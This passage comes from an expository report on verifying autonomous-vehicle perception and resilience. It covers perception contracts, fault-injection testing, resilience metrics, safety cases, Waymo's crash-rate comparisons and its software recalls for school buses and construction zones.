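The paper proves that the corrected system is always safe if conformance holds, but it did not hold in the 12 remaining cases. The researchers learned the range of possible states from about 5,000 samples, and on new test data the true state fell within the estimated range only 91.2% of the time. The proof therefore did not cover about one test sample in 11, and the 73% recovery rate is an experimental result in a simulator. The proof also assumes that an action that is safe in the riskiest state is safe in all the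 others. This is reasonable for a single car ahead, but braking hard for a car that might be 22 metres away can be dangerous if another vehicle is close behind.

Other researchers have tried to strengthen the weak condition. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) criticises an earlier approach of this kind because it relies on measured precision and does not formally bound how often perception errors exceed the assumed range. *VISION-SLS* (2026) reports 100% safety in a test based on a one-tenth-scale racing car, compared with 93% for an earlier method, but its guarantee also requires a valid bound on perception error.

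In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) address what happens when the surroundings change. They build a model with a range for each probability of a perception error, and calculate the highest chance of failure within those ranges. They then use data from a new environment to work out how likely it is that the error probabilities there fall within the same ranges. This lets them make statements such as "We are 90% confident that the chance of a safe trip is at least 99%." If the new environment differs too much from the old one, the 90% figure falls, and engineers can tell that they should not rely on the proof. So far the team has tried the method only on a synthetic path-following task and on a standard toy problem in which a car has to rock its way out of a valley.

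### Robustness around a single image

Many proofs about neural networks concern a different property, called pointwise robustness. A classifier is robust at an image if every image within a set distance of it receives the same label. For example, a tool might prove that changing each pixel's brightness by up to 1% in one photograph cannot change the label from "pedestrian" to "road".

In the TIGARS project, Bloomfield and colleagues could not find a safety claim that this property would support. Engineers can check it around the images they have, but they cannot list all the images the car will receive. The mathematical distance is also a poor measure of what people see, since two images equally far from the original can look completely different. If the pedestrian in the photograph moves half a metre, thousands of pixels change by far more than 1%, and the proof no longer applies. An attacker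 who wants a car to miss a stop sign would also find it easier to cover the sign than to change the image invisibly.

The objection is convincing for safety claims about the vehicle. Perception contracts partly answer it because they limit errors measured in metres, which affect the car, and connect them to a proof about its movement. They do not solve the problem of unlisted images, which remains in the form of the conformance condition. TIGARS itself expected proofs to be more useful for planning. One early success was a network that gives collision-avoidance advice to unmanned aircraft. Engineers could state what it should do because it replaced an existing table of sensor values and advice.

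The project also used standard static analysis tools, which examine code without running it, to check the software around a widely used object detector. The tools found memory leaks, possible divisions by zero in the training code and a fault that could load wrong but plausible values into the network. These faults are unrelated to machine learning, but they could change the detector's output.

### Tracing a failed test to its cause

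A collision in a test does not show which part needs to change. *From Failure to Alignment* (Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework, REAL, that treats each failure as evidence that the requirement, the system or an assumption about the surroundings is wrong. The steps are to discard failures in scenarios outside the intended conditions, group the rest by what prevented the car from meeting its goal, and then consider changes to the data, the model, the rest of the system or the requirements.

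The demonstration is an automatic brake in CARLA, with a learned pedestrian detector and a conventional controller. A search over scenarios revealed three groups of failures: children, who appear small in the image; poor contrast and clutter; and fog. The researchers tried several remedies:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Larger detection model | Detection score up from 0.47 to 0.55, but still late braking at short distances |
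| Retraining with 1,000 examples of children | Collisions in previously failing scenarios down from 100% to 0% in normal weather |
| Retraining with 50 examples of failures | Almost no improvement |
| Gentle braking from 30% confidence, full braking above 85% | Collisions with children down from 100% to 8% (2 of 25 runs) |
| More precise requirements | Explicit limits on visibility, response time and confidence |

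Bennaceur and colleagues attribute the late braking to the larger model's longer computing time. But the model took only 1.6 milliseconds longer per image, and a car at 50 km/h travels about 2 centimetres in that time, so something else probably contributed. They also conclude that the system needed coordinated changes at several levels. Their results give limited support for this, because retraining with 1,000 examples was enough to remove the collisions in the scenarios where they tested it. The cautious brake had 2 collisions in 25 runs, so its true collision rate could be as high as 23%, at 95% confidence. The study was not designed to compare REAL with another process, and no outside stakeholders took part.

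The main value of REAL is that it keeps the requirement itself under suspicion. Combined with the substitution test on the model car, it suggests three questions for any collision:

1. Was the scenario within the ODD? If not, engineers should check why the car was still driving.
2. Does the collision disappear when the planner receives the true positions of all objects? If so, the cause is in perception.
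3. Did the faulty component meet its written requirement? If it did, the requirement was too weak, and a better model that only just meets the same requirement may fail again.

An operator can also change a requirement to avoid fixing the car. It may reasonably exclude thick fog from the operational design domain if its taxis can recognise fog and stop. But it cannot exclude children from a city street, so if the detector misses them, the operator has to improve the detector or make the taxi drive more slowly.

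Every repair also requires a new test, and repeated testing weakens the evidence. Suppose a developer retrains the lane detector 20 times, and each version has a precision of exactly 0.995. Each version has a 5% chance of passing the test with 598 detections, so the chance that at least one passes is 64%, even though none exceeds the limit. Fresh test data for each version do not remove this problem, so the developer also has to record the failed attempts and require higher confidence for later versions.

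## Checking resilience requirements before release

Engineers can test a detector's precision while everything works, but a resilience requirement applies only after a disruption. Its test must therefore cause the disruption and keep recording until the service is back. For the muddy taxi, the test must start before the lens is covered, to measure the detection time, and continue after the taxi has slowed down, to record the washer, the return to normal speed and any relapse.

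A short test can also miss a failure that takes minutes to appear. *LLMs-Powered Real-Time Fault Injection* (2025) describes a simulated car whose accelerator-pedal signal arrived late. The system tolerated the delay for the first two minutes, and unacceptable deviations in engine speed appeared only between 175 and 375 seconds.

A system's task completion rate is a poor indicator of how well it recovers from disturbances. *Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* (2026) compared ten control methods for household robots on 400 tasks. Two of the methods completed 56.3% and 55.8% of their tasks, but one needed 4.8 times as much extra work as the other to recover from disturbances. Similarly, two versions of a driverless taxi's software could complete the same share of trips while one needed far more help from remote assistants.

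### A test procedure

For the muddy camera, an invented procedure might have six steps:

1. Engineers drive the route with a clean camera at least twice, to obtain a baseline and to find out how much the results vary without any disruption.
2. They cover the lens at a set moment, while the taxi is moving and a dummy pedestrian is approaching the road.
3. They repeat the test with 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the lens covered.
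4. They record when the taxi raises an alarm, how far it can reliably see, how fast it drives and when it returns to normal speed. If it does not return, they continue until a replacement vehicle arrives.
5. They repeat each severity step on different roads, in different light and with different patches of mud.
6. They apply a pass rule that they wrote down before the first run.

*RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (2020) is an early example of testing against a fault-free baseline. The researchers drove clean "golden runs" in simulation, then repeated them with camera failures, for a total of 2,700 runs and about 80 hours of driving. However, they altered every image in each faulty run, so the camera never recovered and the results cannot support a requirement on recovery.

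Testing at several levels of severity shows whether performance declines gradually or suddenly. *Robustness and Resilience Evaluation of Eco-Driving Strategies at Signalized Intersections* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of a real car in which a traffic light changed 0, 2, 4 or 6 seconds later than the car had planned for. In *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency* (2026), the share of simulated routes completed collapsed between 150 and 225 milliseconds of one-way delay. Tests at only 100 and 300 milliseconds would not have shown where between them the collapse occurred, so engineers should add finer steps around the point of failure. The household-robot researchers call the highest severity at which performance is still acceptable the "stress capacity", and a requirement can set a minimum for it.

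Demonstrating the earlier requirement, to detect 99% of blocked lenses within 0.5 seconds, at 95% confidence takes 299 independent runs without a failure. Testing four severity steps takes 1,196 runs, or about 400 hours if each lasts 20 minutes. Most of them will have to be run in simulation or on a test bench, with a smaller number on a track to check the simulated mud against real mud.

### Faults in computers, messages and timing

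Fault injection means causing a fault on purpose to find out how the system responds. Yuan and Kurdahi (2026), in *FaultGene*, report such tests on a bench where the driving software runs on a real embedded computer connected to a simulated world. This arrangement can reveal timing problems that a pure simulation may miss. One test delayed camera images so much that the software discarded them. For a modular driving system, the shares of successful runs were:

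| Driving task | 1% of images lost | 2% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following a vehicle | 99.6% | 99.6% | 97.9% | 94.2% |
| Sharp turn | 100% | 99.6% | 96.3% | 88.8% |
| Overtaking | 97.1% | 87.5% | 73.8% | 54.6% |

When the camera lost 10% of its images in each task, the car failed nearly eight times as often when overtaking as when following. The share of lost images alone therefore did not predict how often the car failed. The lowest loss rate in the comparison was 1%, with no fault-free baseline, so some of the failures may have had nothing to do with lost images.

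The pattern of lost images also matters. Losing 10% of images could mean that every tenth image is missing, or that the camera sends no images for 6 seconds of every minute. A taxi at 50 km/h travels 83 metres in those 6 seconds. *A Hardware-Partitioned micro-ROS Mini-Vehicle for Operator-Supervised Neural Driving* (2026) similarly warns that tests with a constant delay do not cover delays that come in bursts. A requirement should therefore limit the longest gap as well as the share of lost images.

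Yuan and Kurdahi also report tests in which a tool flipped one, three or five bits in the processor's registers. Flips in the control software reduced success the most, followed by flips in planning and then perception. This order is plausible because a wrong control command goes straight to the steering or brakes, whereas the next camera image may correct a perception error a tenth of a second later. The results do not mean that perception needs less protection from longer-lasting faults, such as a blocked lens.

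FaultGene is a language model that writes test scenarios imitating such faults. With 10% of images lost, the three tasks ranked in the same order in its scenarios, but the car succeeded in 62.3% of the overtaking tests instead of 54.6%. The scenarios can help engineers decide where to test first, but they cannot replace measured failure rates.

Faults in messages can be harder to notice because the message may still be readable. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) corrupts high-level commands close to the points where the car must act on them, such as the edge of a restricted zone, and checks whether a monitor detects the error before recovery becomes impossible. For a taxi, a wrong instruction to enter a closed tunnel is easy to correct 500 metres before the entrance and much harder at 20 metres, so a test should include both distances.

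### Corrupted and missing sensor data

Guo and Song (2026), in *Hidden Hazards*, tested three driving models that turn camera images into a planned path. They selected 691 recorded scenes with a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist in the car's way and worked out where this hazard appeared in the image. They then placed artificial dirt or glare either over the hazard or at the same height on the far side of the image. For one model, AutoVLA, the results on 688 scenes were:

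| Camera input | Planned paths that collide |
|---|---|
| Clean | 16.1% |
| Clean, second run | 16.0% |
| Dirt away from the hazard | 16.9% |
| Dirt over the hazard | 20.9% |
| Strong glare over the hazard, latest image only | 16.6% |
| Strong glare over the hazard, all four images | 20.9% |

Both patches of dirt had the same severity, but only the one over the hazard significantly increased collisions. The amount of image lost therefore predicted collisions poorly, and the position of the dirt mattered more. When dirt over the hazard caused a new collision, AutoVLA had usually planned to drive further than with a clean image, by 5.4 metres on average. It thus treated a hidden road user much like an empty road. The earlier requirement to mark unseen areas as unknown should prevent this.

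The two rows for glare show why the time of onset matters. AutoVLA receives four images taken half a second apart, and the older, clean ones still show the hazard when the glare begins. All four contain the glare only after 1.5 seconds, so a test that ended after one second would miss the full effect. Guo and Song did not test what happens when the lens becomes clear again.

The percentages are not crash rates, because the car never carried out its plan. Most of the collisions with a clean camera involve a stationary car that the path reaches after more than three seconds, and on the road the model would have planned again several times by then.

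A second model, Qwen-Drive, slowed down when dirt hid the hazard, and its collision rate hardly changed. In fog, its collision rate rose by 8.7 percentage points, but on 599 other scenes that Guo and Song had set aside for a later comparison, the rate was 5.2% both with and without fog. A developer should therefore repeat a test on new scenes before concluding that a disruption does or does not affect the collision rate.

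Losing a whole sensor is easier to define than having one partly covered in dirt. In *SB-BEVFusion* (2026), a detector that combines camera and lidar achieved a mean average precision of 0.67 with both sensors and 0.64 with lidar alone. The best camera-only score was 0.35, from a different detector. The small drop without cameras understates the effect on driving, because the test measured only object detection and a lidar cannot tell whether a traffic light is red.

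Resilience benchmarks now cover many faults. *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* (2026) lists tests with a dead lidar, a narrower lidar view, missing camera images, and rain or fog that affects both sensors at once. However, *Repair Before You Fuse* (2026) points out that benchmarks create faults in different ways and use different severity levels and scoring programs. To choose between two detectors, a developer therefore has to run both through the same test instead of comparing their published scores.

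*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) provides a common set of tools for checking resilience to sensor faults before release. The free software has 94 fault routines, 41 for cameras, 27 for lidar and 26 for radar, each with four severity levels. It adds faults to the sensor data in bursts and labels every frame, so a tester can measure how quickly a monitor detects a burst and how quickly it clears the alarm afterwards. So far the team has shown examples of the altered data, but not how a driving system performs on it.

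### Disturbances in closed-loop driving

In a closed-loop test, the car carries out its decisions, and what it sees next depends on them. In *SWIFT* (2026), researchers delayed a driving model's commands in closed-loop tests on Bench2Drive, the simulated benchmark also used to test Argus. They ran 660 drives for each delay. Until a new command arrived, the car kept its previous steering, throttle and brake settings.

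The driving score fell from 50.2 out of 100 with a delay of 500 milliseconds to 11.3 with a delay of one second, when only six of 660 drives (0.91%) succeeded. The model began its next decision only when the previous command took effect, so with the one-second delay it could take up to two seconds to respond to an event that occurred just after an image was captured. A car moving at 50 km/h travels 28 metres in that time.

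An offline test of the same model could have missed this, because a plan computed from a recorded image gets the same score even if it arrives a second late. Component tests should therefore record how old each output is when the car uses it.

Even without a disruption, offline results can predict driving performance poorly. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared published results for models that researchers had tested both offline and in closed-loop driving. Across seven models, the average error of the planned path did not correlate significantly with the driving score (the rank correlation was −0.36, where −1 would mean that smaller errors always went with better driving). A combined offline score for safety, progress and comfort predicted the driving score much better, with a correlation of 0.90 across eight models. The collision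 component alone had a correlation of only 0.45, partly because the models' collision scores differed little.

The correlation of 0.90 is encouraging for choosing between models, but none of these tests included a fault. A model that ranks first with clean cameras may rank last when one is dirty. With so few models, a single new result could also change the correlation considerably.

Perception losses explain only some collisions. In *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025), 11% to 21% of collisions were with objects the planner had failed to detect, and 71% to 85% were with objects it had detected. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds that a car driving in a closed loop can make up for some perception errors by replanning. A lower detection score can therefore overstate or understate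 the danger. *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) sets a useful example by listing the offline error for each camera and lidar disturbance next to the completion rate and the type of driving failure.

### Measures of resilience

Four measures turn the resilience graph of Mpidi Bita and colleagues into numbers. Let *C*(*t*) be the capability at time *t* as a share of its normal level:

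- **Detection time** runs from the disruption to the alarm.
- **Depth of loss** is 1 minus the lowest value of *C*.
- **Recovery time** runs from the disruption until *C* is back at the required level and has stayed there for a set time.
- **Area lost** is the sum of the loss over time, ∫(1 − *C*(*t*)) d*t*, in capability-seconds.

The engineers should count missing alarms and missing recoveries as failures, and fix the length of the recording in advance. If a monitor raises an alarm after 0.3 seconds in 90 of 100 runs and never raises one in the other ten, its average detection time is 0.3 seconds only because the calculation leaves out the ten worst runs. If the taxi never recovers, the area lost keeps growing for as long as the engineers keep recording.

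The area is attractive as a single score because it combines depth and duration. But consider two invented disruptions to a taxi that normally detects pedestrians 60 metres ahead and needs 26 metres to stop from 50 km/h:

| | Deep, short loss | Shallow, long loss |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of detection range | 60% for 10 seconds | 30% for 60 seconds |
| Area lost | 6 capability-seconds | 18 capability-seconds |
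| Remaining range | 24 metres | 42 metres |
| Can the taxi stop in time from 50 km/h? | No | Yes |

The second disruption loses three times as many capability-seconds as the first, but the first is more dangerous because the taxi could hit a stationary person at about 17 km/h before it slows down. With a limit of 10 capability-seconds, the first disruption would pass and the second, which is harmless, would fail.

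Giving deep losses more weight can correct the score at one speed but not at another. Squaring the loss gives 3.6 for the first disruption and 5.4 for the second, which is still the wrong order. Cubing it gives 2.2 and 1.6, which is the right order at 50 km/h. But at 30 km/h the taxi needs only 11 metres to stop, so neither loss is dangerous and the longer one is the greater nuisance. The right weight depends on the speed, the road and the people nearby, which no fixed formula includes.

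Common driving scores can penalize slow driving more than hitting a pedestrian. In one scoring rule that Wang and colleagues describe, hitting a pedestrian multiplies a car's score by 0.5, and each instance of driving too slowly multiplies it by 0.7. Two instances of slow driving therefore multiply the score by 0.49, a slightly larger penalty than for hitting a pedestrian. Under such a rule, a taxi that correctly slowed down because its camera was muddy could score lower than one that did not slow down.

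A score can also reward a car for getting stuck. *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) found that Bench2Drive's comfort measure mostly reflected how long a car stood still, with a correlation of 0.97 across eight models. The paper proposes a version based on distance, which reduces the correlation to 0.06.

Each requirement therefore needs its own limit. The muddy taxi must meet each of its limits on detection time, speed and recovery time, so a good result on one cannot make up for breaking another. The area is still useful for choosing between designs that meet all the limits.

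Liang's group uses another summary measure, the share of a planned benefit that a car keeps under a disturbance. If a plan should save 100 millilitres of fuel compared with ordinary driving and the car saves 70, the value is 0.7. This works for fuel because savings on one stretch of road make up for waste on another, but it would not work for distance to pedestrians, since giving one pedestrian extra room does not make up for passing too close to another.

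### Disruptions the developers did not expect

Tests with named disruptions cover only the design basis. An independent evaluator can learn something about Type 2 resilience by testing with types of disruption that it has not disclosed to the developers. For example, the developers might prepare for mud, rain and glare, and the evaluator might test with a cracked lens, a camera that repeats its last image and a plastic bag over the lidar.

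The withheld types must differ in kind from the known ones. *GWMDriveVLA* (2026), a benchmark for driving models, includes three image corruptions that were not used in training. Strong compression and random noise are unlike the training corruptions, but motion blur closely resembles a blur that was used. Good performance on motion blur alone would therefore be weak evidence that a model can handle anything new.

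Training a detector on a fault also limits what a test with that fault can show about its resilience. In the sensor-failure study that tested detectors with a dead lidar, the study's own detector was trained with the lidar missing in a quarter of examples and the camera missing in another quarter. This is a sensible way to build a better detector, but success with a missing lidar then shows only that the detector can handle a fault it was trained on.

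Suppose an evaluator picks ten withheld types of disruption at random from a long list, and the taxi handles all of them. The evaluator can then be 95% confident that it would handle at least 74% of the list, because 0.74¹⁰ is about 5%. Raising that to 95% of the list would take 59 types without a failure. The result applies only to disruptions that somebody thought to list. A single failure, however, shows conclusively that there is a disruption the taxi cannot handle. Once developers know a withheld type, they can train for it, so later tests need new ones.

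Combined faults can also cause unexpected behaviour. In the 2025 study with the late pedal signal, a delayed engine-speed sensor together with a stuck pedal sensor moved the simulated car from safe to faulty behaviour. Possenti and colleagues found that researchers rarely test such combinations, with a few exceptions such as simultaneous camera and lidar noise.

Testing every combination of faults is hardly possible. The 94 routines in Yuan and Kurdahi's software form 4,371 pairs, and with four severity levels for each fault there are almost 70,000 combinations. At the 12 minutes per run they assume for their test bench, running each combination once would take about 19 months. It makes sense to begin with faults that share a cause, such as a power cut that disables traffic lights and phones, and faults that disable both a function and its backup.

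### The PRISSMA criteria

PRISSMA, a French research project that ran from 2021 to 2024, drew up requirements for evaluating driverless shuttles and other automated transport that uses AI. For resilience, its report *Tests and Audit Requirements*, by Régnier, Girard-Satabin and colleagues, requires an evaluator to verify that the system still behaves safely or begins a minimal risk manoeuvre when it receives data unlike its training data.

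This is a useful minimum, but as the terms are used here, it is mainly a safety requirement. It doesn't specify how quickly the shuttle must detect a problem, how much service must remain, or how soon it must recover, so a shuttle that stopped at any unfamiliar object and never moved again could pass. The report's example, a pedestrian who steps out away from a crossing, is also too ordinary to test how the shuttle handles unforeseen events.

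Other PRISSMA requirements fill some of the gaps. The supplier's test scenarios must include component failures and situations outside both the ODD and the "resilience domain". According to the report, failure scenarios should check that the manufacturer's fallback modes work as specified, not that the system is safe. This division is sensible because a fallback can work as specified and still be dangerous, as the Cruise taxi's pull-over manoeuvre was.

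The evaluator must also be able to set the test parameters and run the tests with different software from the supplier's, unless an independent body has certified the supplier's software. This is meant to prevent a bug in the supplier's test program from distorting the results, but it would also let an evaluator withhold disruptions. During trials on open roads, a human must monitor the vehicle. If that person works remotely, the supplier has to show that nothing could ever prevent them from taking control. This is stricter than testing whether the connection usually works, and a good test would be a power cut that also disables the phone network.

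### Exercises for the whole fleet

Testing a single taxi cannot reveal a shortage of remote assistants. In the hypothetical power cut, 1,000 taxis each make 2.4 requests an hour while moving, so they would make 2,400 requests an hour if they all kept moving. The 20 assistants can answer only 1,200 an hour in total.

An operator can test the full load without blocking a city's streets by simulating the taxis and sending their requests to the real assistants, through the software they use every day. It can also disconnect one in ten of the simulated taxis, have police and firefighters call the hotline, and hold the exercise at night without warning the staff. A vehicle test would not have revealed the long waits on Waymo's hotline during the San Francisco power cut.

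The exercise must last long enough. If the queue starts empty, the number of taxis waiting after *t* hours is:

500 × (1 − e^(−2.4*t*))

After 10 minutes, 165 taxis are waiting, and a new request takes about 8 minutes to answer. After an hour, 455 are waiting, and the delay is 23 minutes. An operator that observed only the first 10 minutes would see about a third of the backlog present after an hour.

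The exercise should also keep recording after the simulated power returns. If 500 taxis are waiting at that moment and requests fall back to their normal rate, the assistants need almost 29 minutes to clear the queue. An exercise that ended when the traffic lights came back on would miss this period, when stationary taxis could still delay an ambulance.

Such an exercise can show whether the staff, software and procedures cope with a stated load, but not whether that load is realistic, because simulated taxis request help only as often as their designers expect. Assistants may also work faster when they suspect a drill, and simulated taxis do not get in each other's way unless the traffic model includes it. The operator should therefore repeat the exercise with several times the expected number of requests to find the load at which the service breaks down.

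## Checking the requirements against experience on the road

Much of the evidence an operator collects before release rests on assumptions, such as the expected load in a fleet exercise. A safety case records these assumptions so that people can later compare them with what happens on the road.

### Claims, evidence and assumptions

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Bloomfield and colleagues build it from claims, evidence, and arguments that explain why the evidence supports the claims. For the invented taxi fleet, one small part might be:

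| Element | Illustrative content |
|---|---|
| Claim | Perception misses a pedestrian for a whole approach at most 4 times in 10 billion |
| Argument | The camera and the lidar would both have to miss the person, so the two rates multiply |
| Evidence | In tests, each sensor missed one pedestrian in 50,000 |
| Assumption | The lidar performs as well as usual on pedestrians the camera misses |
| Context | City streets within the ODD, with one named software version |

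Both test results could be correct and the claim could still be false, for example if heavy rain affects both sensors. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore want a safety case to cover both whether the system is good enough to deploy and whether it will remain trustworthy as its surroundings change, threats evolve and parts fail.

UL 4600, a US standard for evaluating autonomous products, makes the safety case its central requirement. Koopman led work on the first edition, published in 2020. The standard lists many topics, such as sensor faults, maintenance and the behaviour of people around the vehicle, and developers must address each one or explain why it does not apply. They must also collect field data and revise the case when the data contradict it. The standard sets no maximum crash rate and prescribes no particular technology. A developer could still cover every topic with weak arguments,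 so the quality of the case depends heavily on who checks it.

The developer knows the system best and has the strongest motive to approve it. UL 4600 therefore also calls for an independent assessment, although an assessor paid by the developer may hesitate to reject the safety case. In the EU, an approval authority decides whether to approve a vehicle before it carries passengers, whereas NHTSA mostly acts afterwards. California does require permits. According to Sierra Daily News, new state rules add stricter readiness criteria for them, standards for remote staff and broader data reporting.

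### Indicators that expose a false assumption

A field indicator is a quantity that the operator measures in normal service, with a threshold derived from the safety case. UL 4600 calls it a safety performance indicator. The operator cannot count the pedestrians that neither sensor ever detected, but it can count those that a taxi first detected less than 15 metres away even though nothing was hiding them.

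Suppose the safety case assumes one such late detection per 100,000 pedestrians. The fleet's 4,000 taxis each brake for 10 pedestrians an hour and drive 10 hours a day, so they encounter 400,000 pedestrians a day, and the operator should expect four late detections. If it records 12 in one day, the assumption is probably false, because at the assumed rate 12 or more would occur on only about one day in 1,100. The operator learns this within a day, while demonstrating the fleet's overall target by failure-free driving would take about 20 years.

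Indicators based on the taxi's own sensors miss whatever those sensors miss. If the taxi never detects a person who steps back in time, its records won't show the near miss. Operators therefore also need outside records, such as complaints and police citations. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), by the US accident investigation agency NTSB, describes a school bus in Austin, Texas, with cameras that record vehicles passing its extended stop arms. Such cameras still provide an indicator when the passing car has misread the scene.

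### Crash rates compared with human drivers

Waymo has published several comparisons of its crash rates with those of human drivers. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo (2025), takes crashes from the reports that companies must file with NHTSA and mileage from Waymo, and matches the human benchmark to the same vehicle types, road types and locations. Newer claims appear in Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025), TNW's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* and Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, but none of the three gives confidence intervals.

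| Date of claim | Driverless miles | Outcome | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 (data to January) | 56.7 million | Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections | 96% | 87% to 99% |
| 2025 (data to January) | 56.7 million | Intersection crashes between vehicles in which an airbag deployed | 91% | 76% to 98% |
| December 2025 | Not reported | Injury crashes involving pedestrians | 92% (12 times fewer) | Not reported |
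| June 2026 | Over 170 million | Crashes with serious injury or worse | 92% (13 times fewer) | Not reported |
| November 2026 | Not reported | Serious crashes | 95% | Not reported |
| November 2026 | Not reported | Injury-causing crashes | 82% | Not reported |

The missing confidence intervals matter most for serious crashes, because so few of these crashes occur. If human drivers would have had 39 serious crashes over the same distance and the fleet had three, the reduction would be 13-fold, or 92%. With only three crashes, though, the 95% interval runs from about 78% to 98%, even if the human figure is exact, so the difference between 92% and 95% could easily be due to chance. Still, a 78% reduction would be a large benefit, and the older study's intervals also lie far above zero.

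The evidence on deaths is much weaker, because 170 million miles is well short of the 275 million that *Certified Control* estimates a fleet must drive without a death. A fleet with the same death rate as human drivers would have about a 16% chance of driving 170 million miles without killing anyone.

The benchmark also has to cover the same kind of driving as the service. Waymo began offering freeway rides only in November 2025, according to TNW, so most of its record probably comes from city streets and is weak evidence of how safely it drives on freeways. Human drivers also leave many minor crashes unreported. Researchers can correct for this, but the correction adds uncertainty that a single percentage does not show.

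A crash rate doesn't show which requirement failed. In January 2026, a Waymo taxi struck a child near a school in Santa Monica. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) lists one injury. The collision counts as one injury crash in a crash rate, whether or not a careful driver could have avoided it.

Crash rates don't measure obstruction. The taxis that stalled in San Francisco's power cut and delayed an ambulance affected the crash rate only if another road user hit them. Crash rates also leave out a taxi that passes a stopped school bus without hitting a child, or enters a closed lane when no worker is in its path. Recalls provide better evidence about those requirements.

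### Four recalls

A recall can mean that a requirement was missing, that it was wrong, that the system did not meet it, or that the tests were too weak to reveal the problem. Waymo's filings describe faults in its software but do not classify them in this way, so the last column is inference:

| Recall | Vehicles | Events behind it | Remedy | Likely diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School buses, December 2025 | 3,067 | 12 citations, no collisions | Software, 5 to 17 November 2025 | Wrong priority, poorly tested |
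| Closed freeway lanes, June 2026 | 3,871 | 13 entries into construction zones | Software, 16 to 29 June 2026 | Recognition unmet, wrong priority |
| Closed freeway lanes, November 2026 | 4,488 | 11 incidents, no collisions | In development | Requirement still unmet, earlier fix poorly tested |
| Police hand signals, November 2026 | 4,488 | One collision | Software, completed 6 November 2026 | Missing requirement |

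The figures for the first two recalls come from Waymo's filings with NHTSA. For the November recalls, the vehicle count and the 11 incidents come from *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), which describes the recall documents. Another press report, cited in The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, gives 3,871 vehicles for November. That is the June figure, so the reporter may have repeated it by mistake.

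### Stopped school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus whose red lights are flashing. Waymo's taxis also have a feature that keeps them from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that this feature began to conflict with the stopping rule after the software release of 20 August 2025, which changed how the system predicts what other road users intend. The system then sometimes classified a taxi waiting for a school bus as an obstruction, and the taxi drove on while the lights were still flashing.

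The taxis stopped at first, so they presumably had a requirement to stop. The ranking of the requirements seems to have been wrong, since clearing the way could outweigh staying stopped. The remedy reversed this order. The tests before release were probably too weak as well. Simulating school bus stops with the new predictions might have revealed the fault, if the tests had continued until the bus left.

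Waymo dates the first known event to 22 September, when its monitoring recorded a violation that led to no citation. In October its engineers noticed that violations were increasing and found the cause. On 17 October, media reports about a case in Georgia led NHTSA to open a federal investigation, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Waymo decided on a fix on 30 October and finished installing it on 17 November, eight weeks after the first known event. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo considered its fixes sufficient and declined a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts.

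The violations continued, and Austin's school district had counted 19 since the start of the school year, including one on 1 December, according to CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas*. On 12 January 2026, a taxi in Austin stopped correctly for a bus and asked a remote assistant whether the bus's signals were active. The assistant answered "No", and the taxi drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles passed the same bus, so human drivers did no better there, but a careful driver would have waited.

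The November update could not have prevented the January violation, because the wrong answer came from a person. The requirement to remain stopped applies to the whole service, whereas the recall corrected one cause within the software. A better requirement might be that the taxi must not pass a stopped school bus on an assistant's answer alone while its own sensors indicate active signals. The taxi might sometimes wait a minute or so unnecessarily, but wrongly passing the bus could kill a child.

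On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into whether the fix had worked. Most of the incidents it had identified came after 17 November 2025. Violations therefore continued, but the fix may still have reduced their rate, because the later period was much longer. For example, if incidents fell from two a week over nine weeks to one a week over the next 20 school weeks, there would be 18 before the fix and 20 after it, even though the rate had halved. NHTSA has yet to establish what caused the incidents.

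Waymo says it has received no school bus citations since March 2026 (Wilson, 2026, *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus*). This is encouraging, though citations depend on somebody noticing and reporting the violation. Waymo also argues that recall rules are poorly suited to continuously updated software. It has a point, since it had repaired every affected taxi before it filed the recall. But the filing gave NHTSA a stated remedy and a completion date, which made it easier to check whether the fix worked.

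### Closed freeway lanes and California's ban

In April 2026, six Waymo taxis in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones, five of them on the same day. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had taken operational measures. On 18 May, seven taxis in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributed these entries to the taxis failing to recognise the zone, giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

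The first cause suggests an unmet perception requirement, and the second suggests a wrong ranking in planning. The Phoenix closures also suggest a gap at the service level, because they were planned and the operator could have kept its taxis away without relying on their cameras.

Waymo described the remedy in an amended filing with NHTSA in July. The new software recognises construction zones better, prioritises them over other freeway hazards and slows the car when it may be inside one. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and allowed remote assistants to do more for a taxi that had entered one. Slowing down and getting help are resilience measures because they limit the harm after a taxi fails to stay out. Freeway service began to resume on 25 June.

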